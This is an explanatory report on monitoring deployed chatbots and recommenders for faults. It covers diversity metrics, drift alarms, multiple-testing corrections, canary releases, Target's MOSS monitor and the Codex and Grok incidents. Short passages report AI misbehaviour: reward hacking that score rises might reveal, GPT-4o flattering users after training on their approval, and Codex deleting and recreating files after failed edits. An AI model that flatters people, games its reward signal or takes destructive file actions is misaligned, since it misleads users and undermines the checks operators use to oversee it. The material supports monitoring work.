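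Variety of wording and variety of meaning can also change in opposite directions. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) took 16 replies to each prompt from versions of Olmo 3, an open language model, at different stages of training. On story prompts, training for reasoning raised the adjusted distinct-n from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories became more varied in wording but more alike in content, so an operator who recorded only distinct-n would have seen an improvement.

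The same formulas work for images once an image model supplies the embeddings. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports a Vendi score of 12.0 for the designs of 73 websites, using a version of the score that gives less weight to rare designs. Comparing only the top part of each page raised the score to as high as 16.3. Sorting the sites into six types gave an effective number of 6.0 or 8.0, depending on the formula. All of these figures are defensible, so changes in a measure are informative only if it is calculated the same way each time.

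The usual bootstrap method for estimating uncertainty pushes variety scores down, because it samples with repeats and so adds artificial duplicates. For the websites, the researchers instead drew 66 of the 73 sites without repeats, 1,000 times, and got a range of 11.0 to 12.8.

### Variety in a feed

A recommendation feed chooses existing items, so the operator can count them directly. Catalogue coverage is the number of different items shown in a period divided by the number available. It falls when items stop appearing altogether, but an item shown once counts as much as one shown a million times. Coverage also grows with traffic, so comparisons should use equal numbers of recommendations.

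The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the feed distributes its recommendations. With m items sorted from least to most shown, and x_i the number of times the feed showed item i, it is

G = Σ (2i − m − 1) x_i / (m Σ x_i).

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every item appears equally often and approaches 1 when a single item gets all the recommendations. If a feed makes 1,000 recommendations from ten items, an even spread gives 0, while 910 recommendations for one item and ten for each of the others gives 0.81. Coverage is 100% in both cases. The operator must decide whether to include items that nobody saw. If the ten evenly shown items come from a catalogue of 100, including the other 90 raises the coefficient from 0 to 0.9.

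*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) treats entropy and the Gini coefficient as complementary when chatbots recommend brands. Entropy measures how evenly the brands are spread, and the Gini coefficient measures how dominant the top ones are. Neither measures the variety one person sees, which requires within-list similarity, the mean similarity between items in one user's list, averaged over users.

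Suppose each of 100 users receives ten near-identical videos on a topic specific to that user. Coverage can be high and the Gini coefficient low, while within-list similarity is close to 1. If all 100 users instead receive the same ten varied videos, within-list similarity is normal, but coverage falls to ten items.

### One prompt many times, or many prompts once

Chatbots need a similar distinction. Kirk and colleagues took 16 replies to each of 500 prompts and calculated variety in two ways. Writing D for any variety measure,

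variety for one prompt = average over the 500 prompts of D(the 16 replies to that prompt)

variety across prompts = D(one reply to each of the 500 prompts).

In the summarising experiments, reward training from human preferences greatly reduced the variety of outputs for the same prompt, compared with training on example summaries. The drop in variety across different prompts was much smaller, but it still suggests that the model wrote more similar text whatever the input.

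Two hypothetical software faults show why an operator needs both measures. Suppose a healthy chatbot gives three distinct replies in 16 runs of the same prompt.

| State of the chatbot | Different replies in 16 runs of one prompt | Different replies to 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 3 | 500 |
| A cache keeps returning the first reply to each prompt | 1 | 500 |
| The app loses the user's message, and the model picks one of eight greetings | About 7 | 8 |

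Comparing answers across prompts does not reveal the cache fault, because every question still gets its own answer. A fault that loses the user's message raises variety among the answers to one prompt, and only a comparison across prompts reveals it. Training can produce either pattern. A reward for correct answers can leave the model with a single answer to each question, and a reward that favours one style can spread that style to every subject.

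With live traffic, an operator can mainly measure how much outputs vary across prompts, because most users ask a question only once. This measurement also changes with users' interests, for example during an election or a football tournament. To measure how much outputs vary for a single prompt, the operator has to send a fixed set of prompts repeatedly, which also removes the effect of changing interests.

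How many repeats to run depends on the questions. Żatuchin's rule is to run a pilot and set the number of runs to

n = 4 × (variance between runs of one question) / (variance between questions).

This gives a reliability of 0.8, meaning that real differences between questions account for 80% of the variance in the averaged results. Across 250 different questions about brands, one or two runs were enough. For five wordings of a single question about gifts, reliability was only 0.27 after five runs, with an interval from 0 to 0.52, so the number of runs needed remains uncertain. Żatuchin, who is affiliated with a company that sells the method, withdrew earlier fixed recommendations after finding that some of the underlying results came from synthetic data.

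Żatuchin also warns that outputs can drift while the model's version name stays the same, because a provider may change its routing, safety filters or numerical precision. Repeating the fixed prompts on a schedule can catch such drift.

### How uniform normal chatbots are

Even chatbots that are working normally repeat themselves a lot. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts from real users. In 79% of cases, the mean similarity among a model's replies to the same prompt exceeded 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired replies. Different models also gave similar replies, with mean similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

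Schaeffer and colleagues dispute how much of this similarity reflects a lack of ideas. Replies to unrelated prompts are bound to differ, so they used replies to the same prompt that expressed different ideas as a baseline. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller. The researchers had no reliable set of human answers for comparison.

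The newer models were no more varied on the original measure, with a mean similarity of 0.805. When the 15 chatbots wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 replies compared it to a river. But the effective number of comparisons was 6.23, because 132 replies offered several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 replies that chose one, the effective number was 1.86. The share of the largest cluster would make the river's dominance obvious, but an effective number of six could easily be mistaken for healthy variety.

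In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) judged 1,100 pairs of replies on whether someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A classifier trained on 1,000 of these judgments agreed with 79% of the remaining 100. Their measure, distinct_k, is the number of meaningfully different replies in k runs of a prompt. In ten runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76, GPT-4o 2.88 and the very small Llama 3.2 1B 6.74. Replacing a small model with a better one could therefore cut variety by more than half even if the system has no fault.

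Low variety is also poor evidence that a reward is responsible. Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3 through three stages of training: on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and with a reward. In the reasoning version, the first stage removed 62% of the original variety of meaning, the second removed another 4%, and the third restored 4%. Versions trained with a reward alone kept 93%, although they were much less accurate. These results cover one family of fairly small models, and Kirk and colleagues found a large loss from reward training in a different model, LLaMA 7B. An operator who finds low variety still has to establish which stage caused it.

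Some loss of variety is desirable, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct answers. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% remained, so most of the loss there came from the removal of wrong answers.

Standing instructions affect the baseline too. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to act as a poet who avoids clichés, effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the embeddings vary in, rose from 17.4 to 28.9 within a model. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, an increase that could have been due to chance. After editing its standing instructions, a company should record a new baseline before attributing a change to the weights.

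### Over-used words and other blind spots

A single overused word barely affects any of these scores. Suppose a word's frequency rises from 1 in 100,000 words to 1 in 5,000. If replies average 250 words, the word used to appear in about one reply in 400 and now appears in one in 20, often enough for regular users to notice. In a language with 10 bits of entropy per word, entropy rises by less than 0.001 bits per word. The replies also stay in the same topic clusters. The goblin references that OpenAI traced to a reward are an example.

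The remedy is a list of words whose use has risen. For each word, the operator counts the replies that contain it in the current batch, a, and in a baseline batch of the same size, b, then ranks words by

(a + 0.5) / (b + 0.5).

A word that goes from appearing in 25 replies to 500 scores 19.6, and one that goes from 0 to 3 scores 7. Without the 0.5 added to each count, the second word's ratio would be infinite and it would top the list. Leaving out words that the user wrote first removes many changes caused by the news. The same method works for opening phrases, emoji and punctuation.

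The list has to rank words and phrases by how much their frequency has increased, not by frequency alone, because normal models also use some of them very often. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open models, and every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model exceeded 2%. The Ministral 3 models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), which tested models on a word-association task, each model's ten most-used words made up 25.5% of its output on average.

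Words that never occurred in the baseline are worth listing separately. Matthews and Hamilton looked for words that only one family of models used and found "unwavsystem" in poems by OLMo, apparently because the model had produced the token "system" in place of the apostrophe in "unwav'ring". They also found "eting", but this came from their own processing, which had split "fle-eting" at the hyphen. Such a list can therefore include both output faults and logging faults.

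The random words in garbled text raise distinct-n and can raise the Vendi score, so an operator should investigate unusual increases in measured variety as well as falls. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* proposes measuring variety only among outputs that meet a quality threshold, which would exclude the nonsense. The operator should also record the share of outputs that fail the threshold, because a system that returns 90% nonsense could look healthy on the remaining 10%.

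No score shows what the repetition looks like. *Beyond One Output* (2026) makes this point about people who revise prompts, and it applies equally to operators. The same fall in entropy could come from 910 identical apologies or from 910 good answers about a breaking news story, so someone has to read a few replies from the largest cluster and a few that fit no cluster.

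## Turning measurements into alarms

An alarm compares a recent stretch of some measurement with its baseline and goes off when the difference passes a threshold. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, writes the moment of the alarm as

τ = the first t at which W(Z_1, …, Z_t) > b

where Z_t is the score for interaction t (for example, 1 for a blank reply and 0 for any other), W is a statistic calculated from the scores so far, and b is the threshold. A higher b means fewer false alarms but a longer wait before a real fault sets one off.

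### Baseline, window and threshold

The baseline should come from a period when the system worked and from comparable traffic. People use a chatbot differently on Monday morning and on Sunday night, so an hourly check works better when it compares each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks than with the hour before.

The length of the window determines which faults a check can find. A fault that blanks 10% of replies for one hour adds only 0.4 percentage points to the day's share of blank replies, so a daily check could easily miss it. Comparing one short window with the next can miss gradual changes. If a word becomes 5% more common every week, a check that compares each week with the last never finds more than a 5% rise, yet after a year the word is 12.6 times as common. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes the same trade-off for drift detectors, programs that monitor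 a data stream for changes. An operator therefore needs at least two checks, one that compares a short window with recent days to find sudden faults, and one that compares a longer window with an older baseline to find gradual ones.

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the team can investigate. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) recommends setting it by the long-run false alarm rate that people will tolerate, not by a conventional figure such as 5%. It also warns that a monitor that detects any kind of change will go off when a model improves, so someone has to check whether the model got better or worse.

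### How many replies a check needs

Suppose a word normally appears in 0.10% of a chatbot's replies, and a new model raises this to 0.275%. These rates are invented, but OpenAI measured the same 175% rise for "goblin" after launching GPT-5.1, and it did not look especially alarming at the time.

Counts of rare, independent events roughly follow the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of seeing k events when m are expected is e^(−m) m^k / k!. The p-value in the table is the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one if nothing has changed.

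| | 1,000 replies | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected count at the normal rate | 1 | 10 |
| Expected count after the rise | 2.75 | 27.5 |
| p-value of a typical count after the rise | 0.08 (for 3) | 0.000006 (for 27) |
| Count that gives a p-value below 0.001 | 6 | 22 |
| Chance of reaching that count after the rise | 6% | 88% |

Finding 27 occurrences in 10,000 replies is clearly above normal, but an operator who checks only 1,000 replies might find three, and about one in twelve normal batches of that size also contains three.

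Small batches can also cause false alarms with more elaborate measures. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census income records and drew every daily batch from the baseline data, so any alarm was false. One of the detectors, the population stability index, is common in industry. It sorts the baseline into ten equally full bins and adds up (a − b) ln(a/b) across them, where a and b are the shares of the new batch and the baseline in each bin. At the usual threshold of 0.2, it gave false alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. By chance alone, the index averages about 9/n for a batch of n records, or 0.18 for 50 records, so a threshold of 0.2 means little without a stated batch size.

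### Thousands of checks a day

A team that tests 5,000 words every hour runs 120,000 tests a day. If each test has a 0.001 chance of a false alarm, the team will get about 120 false alarms a day and will soon stop reading alarms.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day below 5%, a test can raise an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.05/120,000, or about 0.0000004. The word in the example must then appear 30 times in 10,000 replies instead of 22, and the chance of catching the rise in a given hour drops from 88% to 34%.

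Testing less often loses less sensitivity. If the service writes 10,000 replies an hour, a daily check covers 240,000 replies, in which the team would expect 240 occurrences of the word and see about 660. Correcting for 5,000 tests puts the threshold at roughly 310, so the rise is easily detected, although the team may learn of it a day late. The team could instead require a p-value below 0.001 in two consecutive hours, which cuts false alarms to about 0.12 a day and still catches the rise in 77% of two-hour periods. But this calculation assumes that the hours are independent, which isn't true when an event such as a football final makes the same word more common all evening.

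A team that reviews a ranked list of words may prefer to limit the share of false entries on it. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position i where the p-value is below 0.1 × i/5,000. Flagging every word up to that position keeps the expected share of false entries at or below 10% if the tests are independent.

Singh reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms in the simulation, but the detailed counts are identical with and without it for every detector that had both versions. The argument for the correction is therefore based on the arithmetic of multiple testing, not on the simulation results.

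### Checking after every reply

Dashboards make it easy to repeat a test whenever new data arrives, but an ordinary test limits false alarms only if it is run once, at a time chosen in advance. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) took streams of evaluation scores in which nothing changed and ran an ordinary test at the 5% level on a rolling window after every observation. The test gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A sequential test, which is designed for continuous checking, did so on 3%.

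Li's test works like a series of bets, and the same idea applies to the word in the example. The operator starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 2.75 whenever a reply contains the word, and multiplies it by 0.99825 whenever a reply does not. Those are the ratios of the new probabilities to the old ones, 0.275%/0.10% and 99.725%/99.90%. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

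0.001 × 2.75 + 0.999 × 0.99825 = 1.

Ville's inequality then guarantees that the probability of the stake ever reaching 1/α is at most α, however often the operator checks.

If the word has become more common, the stake typically grows 2.8-fold with every 1,000 replies. Keeping the total chance of a false alarm below 5% across 5,000 words requires an α of 0.00001 for each word, so the alarm goes off when a stake reaches 100,000. That takes about 11,000 replies, or about 11 hours for a service with 1,000 replies an hour. Such a service would have almost no chance of noticing the rise from any single hour's replies.

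During normal operation the stake roughly halves with every 1,000 replies, so if a fault begins months later, the stake must first recover all of that loss before it can trigger an alarm. The cumulative-sum method avoids this by returning the stake to 1 whenever it falls lower, but its guarantee then covers the average time between false alarms, not the chance of ever having one. Restarting after an alarm also weakens the guarantee. *What Changed?* (2026) notes that each restart begins a new guarantee, so an operator who wants to limit the chance of a false alarm over the system's lifetime has to divide the allowed chance among the periods, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the next, and so on.

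### Rises in a small part of the traffic

Suppose a word becomes ten times as common, but only in a slice that makes up 2.5% of traffic. The total rises to

0.975 × 1 + 0.025 × 10 = 1.225

times its old value, an increase of only about 22%. With 240,000 replies a day and a normal frequency of 0.10%, the overall count goes from 240 to 294. Chance produces a count that high about four times in 10,000, so among 5,000 words an operator should expect a couple of equally large rises every day. In the slice itself, the count goes from 6 to 60, which no one could mistake for chance.

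The 2.5% figure is realistic. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others.

Averages over a whole service also hide drops in quality. Li made answers worse on one criterion within one topic, such as helpfulness in creative writing. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected a mild version of this fault, even when a strong AI judge scored 30% of the answers. Separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same amount of judging. Several faults at once make the average even harder to interpret. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints each affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, so users reported very different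 symptoms.

However, slicing multiplies the number of tests. Checking 5,000 words in 40 slices takes 200,000 tests per round, most of them on tiny counts. It seems sensible to run a few basic counts on every slice, such as blank replies and replies that hit the length limit, and to check the full word list only on large slices and on settings that had their own reward in training.

### MOSS, a monitor for a shop's recommendations

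The American retailer Target runs separate checks for sudden and slow changes. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Target's Model Sanity Service, which has monitored recommendations, search results and offers for over six months.

Every four hours, MOSS samples products in proportion to their traffic, with a minimum share for obscure ones, and retrieves their recommendations. OpenAI's o3 model receives the product titles and a description of the recommendations' purpose, such as finding substitutes or things to buy together. It scores each product-recommendation pair from 1 to 10 and explains the score. A score of 3 or less triggers an alert for that pair, and the model then classifies the problem in response to a second prompt, for example as a wrong category or bad data.

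The drift checks use the mean score and the share of low-scoring pairs, separately for each type of recommendation.

| Check | Comparison | Warning | Critical alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden fall | Current run against the past 7 days | Score down 1.5 points, or low-scoring share up 15 percentage points | Down 2.5 points, or up 25 percentage points |
| Suspicious rise | Current run against the past 7 days | Score up 2.0 points | – |
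| Gradual decline | Past 7 days against the past 30 | Score down 1.0 point, or low-scoring share up 10 percentage points | Down 2.0 points, or up 20 percentage points |

The seven-day baseline covers about 42 runs and gives more weight to runs with more pairs. MOSS sends no drift alerts until it has three days of history. It also flags suspicious rises, because a sudden jump in a stable score is more likely to come from faulty data than from better recommendations. Such an alert could also reveal reward hacking in a system trained on a similar score.

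The gradual check can miss a large decline if it happens slowly. When the score falls steadily, the seven-day average lags today's score by about 3.5 days and the 30-day average lags it by 15, so the check measures only about 11.5 days of decline. If a system loses one point a month, the two averages differ by 0.38 points, well below the warning level. The system could lose four points out of ten in four months without setting off either score check. The low-scoring share would have to grow by about 26 percentage points a month to trigger a warning. A third comparison, with a fixed period when the recommendations were known to be good, would catch these slow declines.

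Chance may also sometimes set off the check for sudden rises. In one run, only 247 of 1,773 pairs were for products to buy together. If each product brings ten recommendations, those pairs come from about 25 products. Judging by the uncertainty that Nesen and colleagues report for a similar sample of 99 products, a rise of 15 percentage points would be about 2.3 standard errors, which would mean roughly one false warning every two weeks for this type of recommendation alone.

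To test the judge, two reviewers labelled 498 pairs, and a third settled their disagreements. The table covers the 421 pairs that all the main methods could score. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that the reviewers considered bad, and recall is the share of bad pairs that the method flagged. F1 combines the two. AUC is the probability that the method ranks a random bad pair as worse than a random good one, so random ranking would score 0.5.

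| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, original prompt | 0.574 | 0.753 | 0.652 | 0.871 |
| o3, prompt in use | 0.529 | 0.584 | 0.556 | 0.829 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.573 | 0.714 | 0.636 | 0.856 |
| GPT-5 | 0.527 | 0.766 | 0.624 | 0.836 |
| Target's own embeddings | 0.458 | 0.636 | 0.533 | 0.794 |
| SBERT, a public embedding model | 0.462 | 0.558 | 0.506 | 0.760 |

Target uses the weaker of the two o3 prompts because its answers are easier for software to read and it raises fewer alerts. On related items, the most common type, it wrongly flags 9.8% of good pairs, down from 16.3%. On substitutes, it finds only 31.6% of bad pairs, down from 63.2%. o3 did better on search results, with an F1 of 0.831 and an AUC of 0.884 at the original threshold on 466 pairs from 21 queries. For offers, reviewers confirmed 94 of 113 flagged cases.

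Experts also reviewed 116 alerts about recommendations and judged 98 (84.5%) to be actionable. Of those, 65 met the strict definition of a bad pair, and the rest were borderline cases the experts considered worth a look. These alerts concerned individual pairs and came from the original prompt with a stricter threshold, so the 84.5% does not apply to the current prompt or the drift checks.

MOSS led to the discovery of two serious defects. In the first, alerts about related items clustered among rarely visited products in a few categories. Engineers traced them to an error in the statistics of a collaborative-filtering step, which recommends items based on other shoppers' behaviour. Site-wide clicks and sales would probably not have revealed the error. In the second, the recommendations for a children's board book included an adult horror paperback and an adult romance novel, both of which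 scored 1. They came from a source that filled empty places in the list. On 99 products, a newer set of algorithms cut the share of low-scoring recommendations from 41.6% to 9.8%, but it also returned only about a third as many recommendations.

Both faults were software defects, so there is no evidence yet that MOSS can find a fault caused by reward. Nesen and colleagues do not credit the drift checks with finding either one. They chose the thresholds by judgement and have not yet tested detection delay or false-alarm rates on new data with the settings fixed in advance.

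### When the baseline or the judge has changed

A rolling baseline gradually absorbs the fault it is supposed to reveal. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) simulated AI agents whose tool use slowly changed, and found that the anomaly score rose at first, then fell as the changed behaviour entered the baseline.

Freezing the baseline causes the opposite error. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a detector with a frozen baseline raised alarms on 29 of the 30 fault-free batches where demand differed from the baseline, and on none of the 15 where demand matched it. The detector had correctly found a change in the traffic, not in the system. A fixed set of prompts can distinguish between these two kinds of change.

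Some monitors replace the baseline only after an alarm. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares each new sample of replies with a fixed baseline sample and adds up the evidence over time. When it declares a change, the newest sample becomes the baseline. In tests, replacing the model or the software that ran it set off an alarm at the next hourly check, while a small cut in the randomness setting took 18 checks. An unrepaired fault becomes part of the baseline after a single alarm, so the last known good sample is worth keeping too.

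An unannounced update can change the AI model used as a judge, too. Changing the judge's prompt alone can ruin its scores. When Nesen and colleagues gave GPT-5 the instructions they had tuned for o3, its AUC fell from 0.836 to 0.528, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Li's solution is a set of 200 answers with fixed human ratings. The judge rescores one of them for every five live answers. The product cannot alter these answers, so a shift in the gap between the judge's ratings and the human ratings means that the judge has changed. When Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient model, the method detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. It never attributed the change to the product, partly because the product monitor looked only for falling scores and a lenient judge raises them. Giving the judge harsher instructions was a fairer test.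 When the method waited for 300 live answers before attributing a change to the product, it identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and all 120 on the second.

The judge has to rescore the fixed answers often enough. With 50 fixed answers and one rescoring for every 20 live answers, the method wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated changes in the judge to the product. A company that acted on those results would have rolled back a product that was working properly.

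### Canary releases

In a canary release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares it with the old version, the control, over the same period. This avoids an outdated baseline, because news and working hours affect both groups. Google's *Canarying Releases* warns against replacing the whole system and comparing before with after, because a Monday release would compare a working day with a weekend. Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta*, about a tool for automating the comparison, recommends also starting a fresh copy of the old version, so that both versions have just started up.

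If a new version fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate rises by only one percentage point, so the operator needs separate figures for each version. Google advises running one canary at a time and tracking no more than about a dozen measures. An hourly error rate is a poor choice for a 30-minute canary because it includes errors from before the release.

Chatbots make it harder to keep the canary and control groups separate. Google describes a case where a canary's response changes a user's next request, which then goes to the control. In a conversation, the control would also receive the canary's earlier replies as input and might continue their style. Assigning each conversation, or each user, to a single version prevents this.

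Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, found that engineers at Netflix were repeatedly running statistical tests designed to be run once. Their replacement allows constant checking. It compares whole distributions, because a release can make the longest delays worse without changing the average. For each value, it puts a confidence band around the measured share of data below that value. With 10,000 measurements and 99% confidence, their formulas give a band of ±1.6 percentage points for a single look and ±2.9 for unlimited looks, so constant checking needs about three times as much data for the same precision.

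The test was still much faster than the older ones, which would have taken 30 minutes or more. It took about 65 seconds to detect slower video starts and about 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) offers a similar method for counts of events, which would suit errors, blank replies or individual words.

A canary can pass this comparison and still be faulty. Google's internal canary service checks whether the new version is "meaningfully worse" than the control, not whether either is healthy, according to ACM Queue (2018). If the previous model already overused a word, the comparison shows only the additional increase. Google therefore recommends using absolute limits alongside the comparison, such as a maximum share of failed requests.

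Subtle faults in text also take far longer to find than broken video. If a system produces 10,000 replies an hour, a canary with 1% of the traffic produces 100. At that rate, the betting test would need about 110 hours to find the word that rose from 0.10% to 0.275%. If blank replies rose from 0.1% to 5%, a similar test would need about 80 replies, which would take less than an hour. Google's advice to enlarge a canary in stages therefore fits well. The canary could run at 1% for an hour to catch blanks and errors, then at 5% for about a day to catch changes in wording.

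## Reading user reports and testing from outside

Users notice faults that nobody thought to count. The language switches in OpenAI's Codex affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Even at 0.25%, a test of 500 sessions would have a 29% chance of containing none. A programmer notices immediately when an English answer ends in Korean, but can't see anyone else's answers, so user reports show what a fault looks like much better than they show how common it is.

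A complete outage can cause a sharp rise in user reports. When xAI's chatbot Grok went down on August 4, 2026, complaints on the outage tracker Downdetector rose to 1,605 from a normal level of 4, according to Notebookcheck's *Grok is currently down for thousands of users*. Degenerate output is less likely to cause such a spike, because most users may still get good answers and the rest can ask again.

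### Why complaints can rise without a fault

Complaints increase as use grows, even if the model fails no more often. If one session in 10,000 leads to a complaint, a service that grows from one million sessions a week to three million will go from 100 complaints a week to 300. Dividing complaints by sessions corrects for this growth, but not for changes in how people use the model. Users who like a new model may give it harder tasks, so it fails more often even though the model itself hasn't changed. A new model can also draw complaints simply because some people dislike any unfamiliar style.

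The people who post are a small and unusual sample. Suppose a chatbot that is working normally gives 1,000 people a poor answer every day, and 1% of them, or ten people, post about it. If a popular thread then claims that the model has got worse, and 10% of disappointed users start posting, the count rises to 100 a day even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The thread probably also names a suspected cause, which later posts repeat. Reports from before the thread are therefore worth more, especially if people who haven't been in contact describe the same odd detail.

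Normal dashboards are still not a good reason to dismiss a wave of complaints. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints, and the company later found three real faults.

Thumbs-up ratings need extra care because they may be part of the reward. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) notes that OpenAI blamed GPT-4o's flattery on an update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval. If a model is trained to raise its thumbs-up rate, an operator can't use that rate to check whether training went well. Signals that training did not use are safer, such as how often people rephrase a question, interrupt an agent or undo its edits.

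### What makes a report usable

A good report lets an engineer find the record of what happened. In a reply to Claude Code users, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) said he had read five transcripts that he found through their feedback IDs. Every request was set to high reasoning effort, so he could rule out the default effort setting as the cause. In the turns where the model invented facts, such as a version number, it had produced no reasoning. He then suspected a feature that lets the model decide how long to reason.

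| What to record | What it helps to tell apart |
|---|---|
| Exact time and time zone | A fault that began with a release and one that began earlier |
| App, version and route (app, website or developer access) | A product-layer fault and a fault in the model or servers |
| Model name and any build code | A changed model and changed use |
| Settings, language and connected tools | A fault in one slice and a general one |
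| Request or feedback ID | One group of servers and all the others |
| Full input and output, copied as text | Missing text and text that the screen failed to display |
| Failures and attempts, including attempts in a new conversation | A random fault and one that the input triggers |

The model name alone is not enough to identify the system that produced an output. OpenAI's developer service returns a code called the system fingerprint, meant to help identify the set-up behind a reply. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of this code over two months for six model names. None of the names, even those with a fixed date, referred to a stable enough set-up. Claude Code can also pass part of a task to Haiku, a cheaper model. According to InfoQ, users pointed out that only detailed logs show this hand-over, so a complaint about one model may concern the work of another.

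Recurrence is easy to misread. If a fault strikes each reply independently with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a fault affects 1% of replies, an outside tester has less than a 10% chance of seeing it in ten attempts. A 95% chance takes 299 attempts, or about 1,200 if the fault affects 0.25% of replies. If the fault is confined to one group of servers, attempts from a single account may never reach it. Engineers inside the company can also have trouble reproducing a fault. Anthropic's team struggled at first to reproduce the bug that erased Claude Code's reasoning because two unrelated experiments interfered.

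### The Codex investigation

OpenAI's October 2025 investigation of Codex began with user reports alone. Around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex on September 15, a growing number of users wrote that the coding agent had got worse. Tibo and the Codex team saw no immediate evidence of this in their own use or in their main product metrics, but they assigned some of their best engineers to investigate full time.

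The team first improved the reports. A new version of the agent's feedback command let users mark a result as a bug, good, bad or other, and add a comment. Engineers could then trace the conversation through OpenAI's systems to the exact hardware that had run it. The team wanted enough feedback to notice an unusual pattern on any cluster (a group of servers) or type of hardware. Asking for good results as well as bad ones helps because a busy cluster will collect more of both. With new tools for looking up reports, the team began to triage more than 100 issues a day.

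The engineers also reduced the ways users' set-ups could differ. They removed over 60 feature flags, which turn a feature on for some users and off for others, and started removing 80 more. Sixty independent flags allow about 10^18 combinations, far too many to test. All OpenAI employees moved to the same set-up as customers so that they would meet the same faults. Meanwhile, a separate team spent Monday to Friday thinking up possible causes and ruling out or fixing each one.

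The team also used statistics to search for causes that users could not see. They trained models to relate hourly user retention, a measure of whether people keep using the product, to the AI model, software version, operating system, time of day, cluster, hardware and payment plan. Users don't choose the hardware that runs their requests, so a link between hardware and retention is better evidence of a fault than a link with payment plan or operating system, which could reflect the kind of person who chose it. Some of the older hardware did slightly worse on the team's tests, the retention models gave this some support, and OpenAI took that hardware out of service.

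Other findings came from particular kinds of complaint.

| What users reported | What the team found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble with compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary | More sessions were using it, and accuracy fell with each compaction | Stopped making summaries of summaries; added a warning |
| Tasks taking much longer | Response times had improved, but the model sometimes retried tasks with ever longer time limits | Work on how models handle long processes |
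| Files deleted and created again | The model did this after failing to apply an edit, and an interruption could leave the file missing | Limits on risky sequences of edits; changes to future models |
| Answers switching language | A bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may pick | Corrected code |

Users who complained about slow tasks were right about the symptom, even though the obvious measurement suggested otherwise. Each response was arriving faster than before, but the whole task could still take longer. The retries and the deleted files also seem to come from the model's learned behaviour, since the team looked to future models for a lasting fix, but Tibo does not trace either one to a reward.

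Several searches found no cause for the decline. The team tested every version of the Codex program from 0.40 onwards, the effect of turning on web search, and two months of changes to the standing instructions. They also reviewed over 100 code changes to the service that passes requests to the model. When they looked more closely at delays, they found a caching problem that could add 50 milliseconds to a request, but a delay that short would not make the model seem worse at programming.

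The investigation found no single large cause. Tibo attributes the complaints to a combination of smaller faults and changes in how people used Codex. More people were using it, more often, and they were connecting more outside tools, although typical session length had stayed about the same. The team did not estimate how much each factor contributed, so it is unclear how much Codex had got worse and how much more its users were asking of it.

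### Grok's gibberish in August 2026

Reports about Grok in August 2026 never led to a published diagnosis. From August 19, users of a version called Grok Lite complained of replies made of unrelated words. One person asked for a PDF and received text that began "match it without your and they and two for planets". According to Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time*, another user found that Grok's source links led to research sites about reinforcement learning. TechCrunch reporters could not reproduce the fault.

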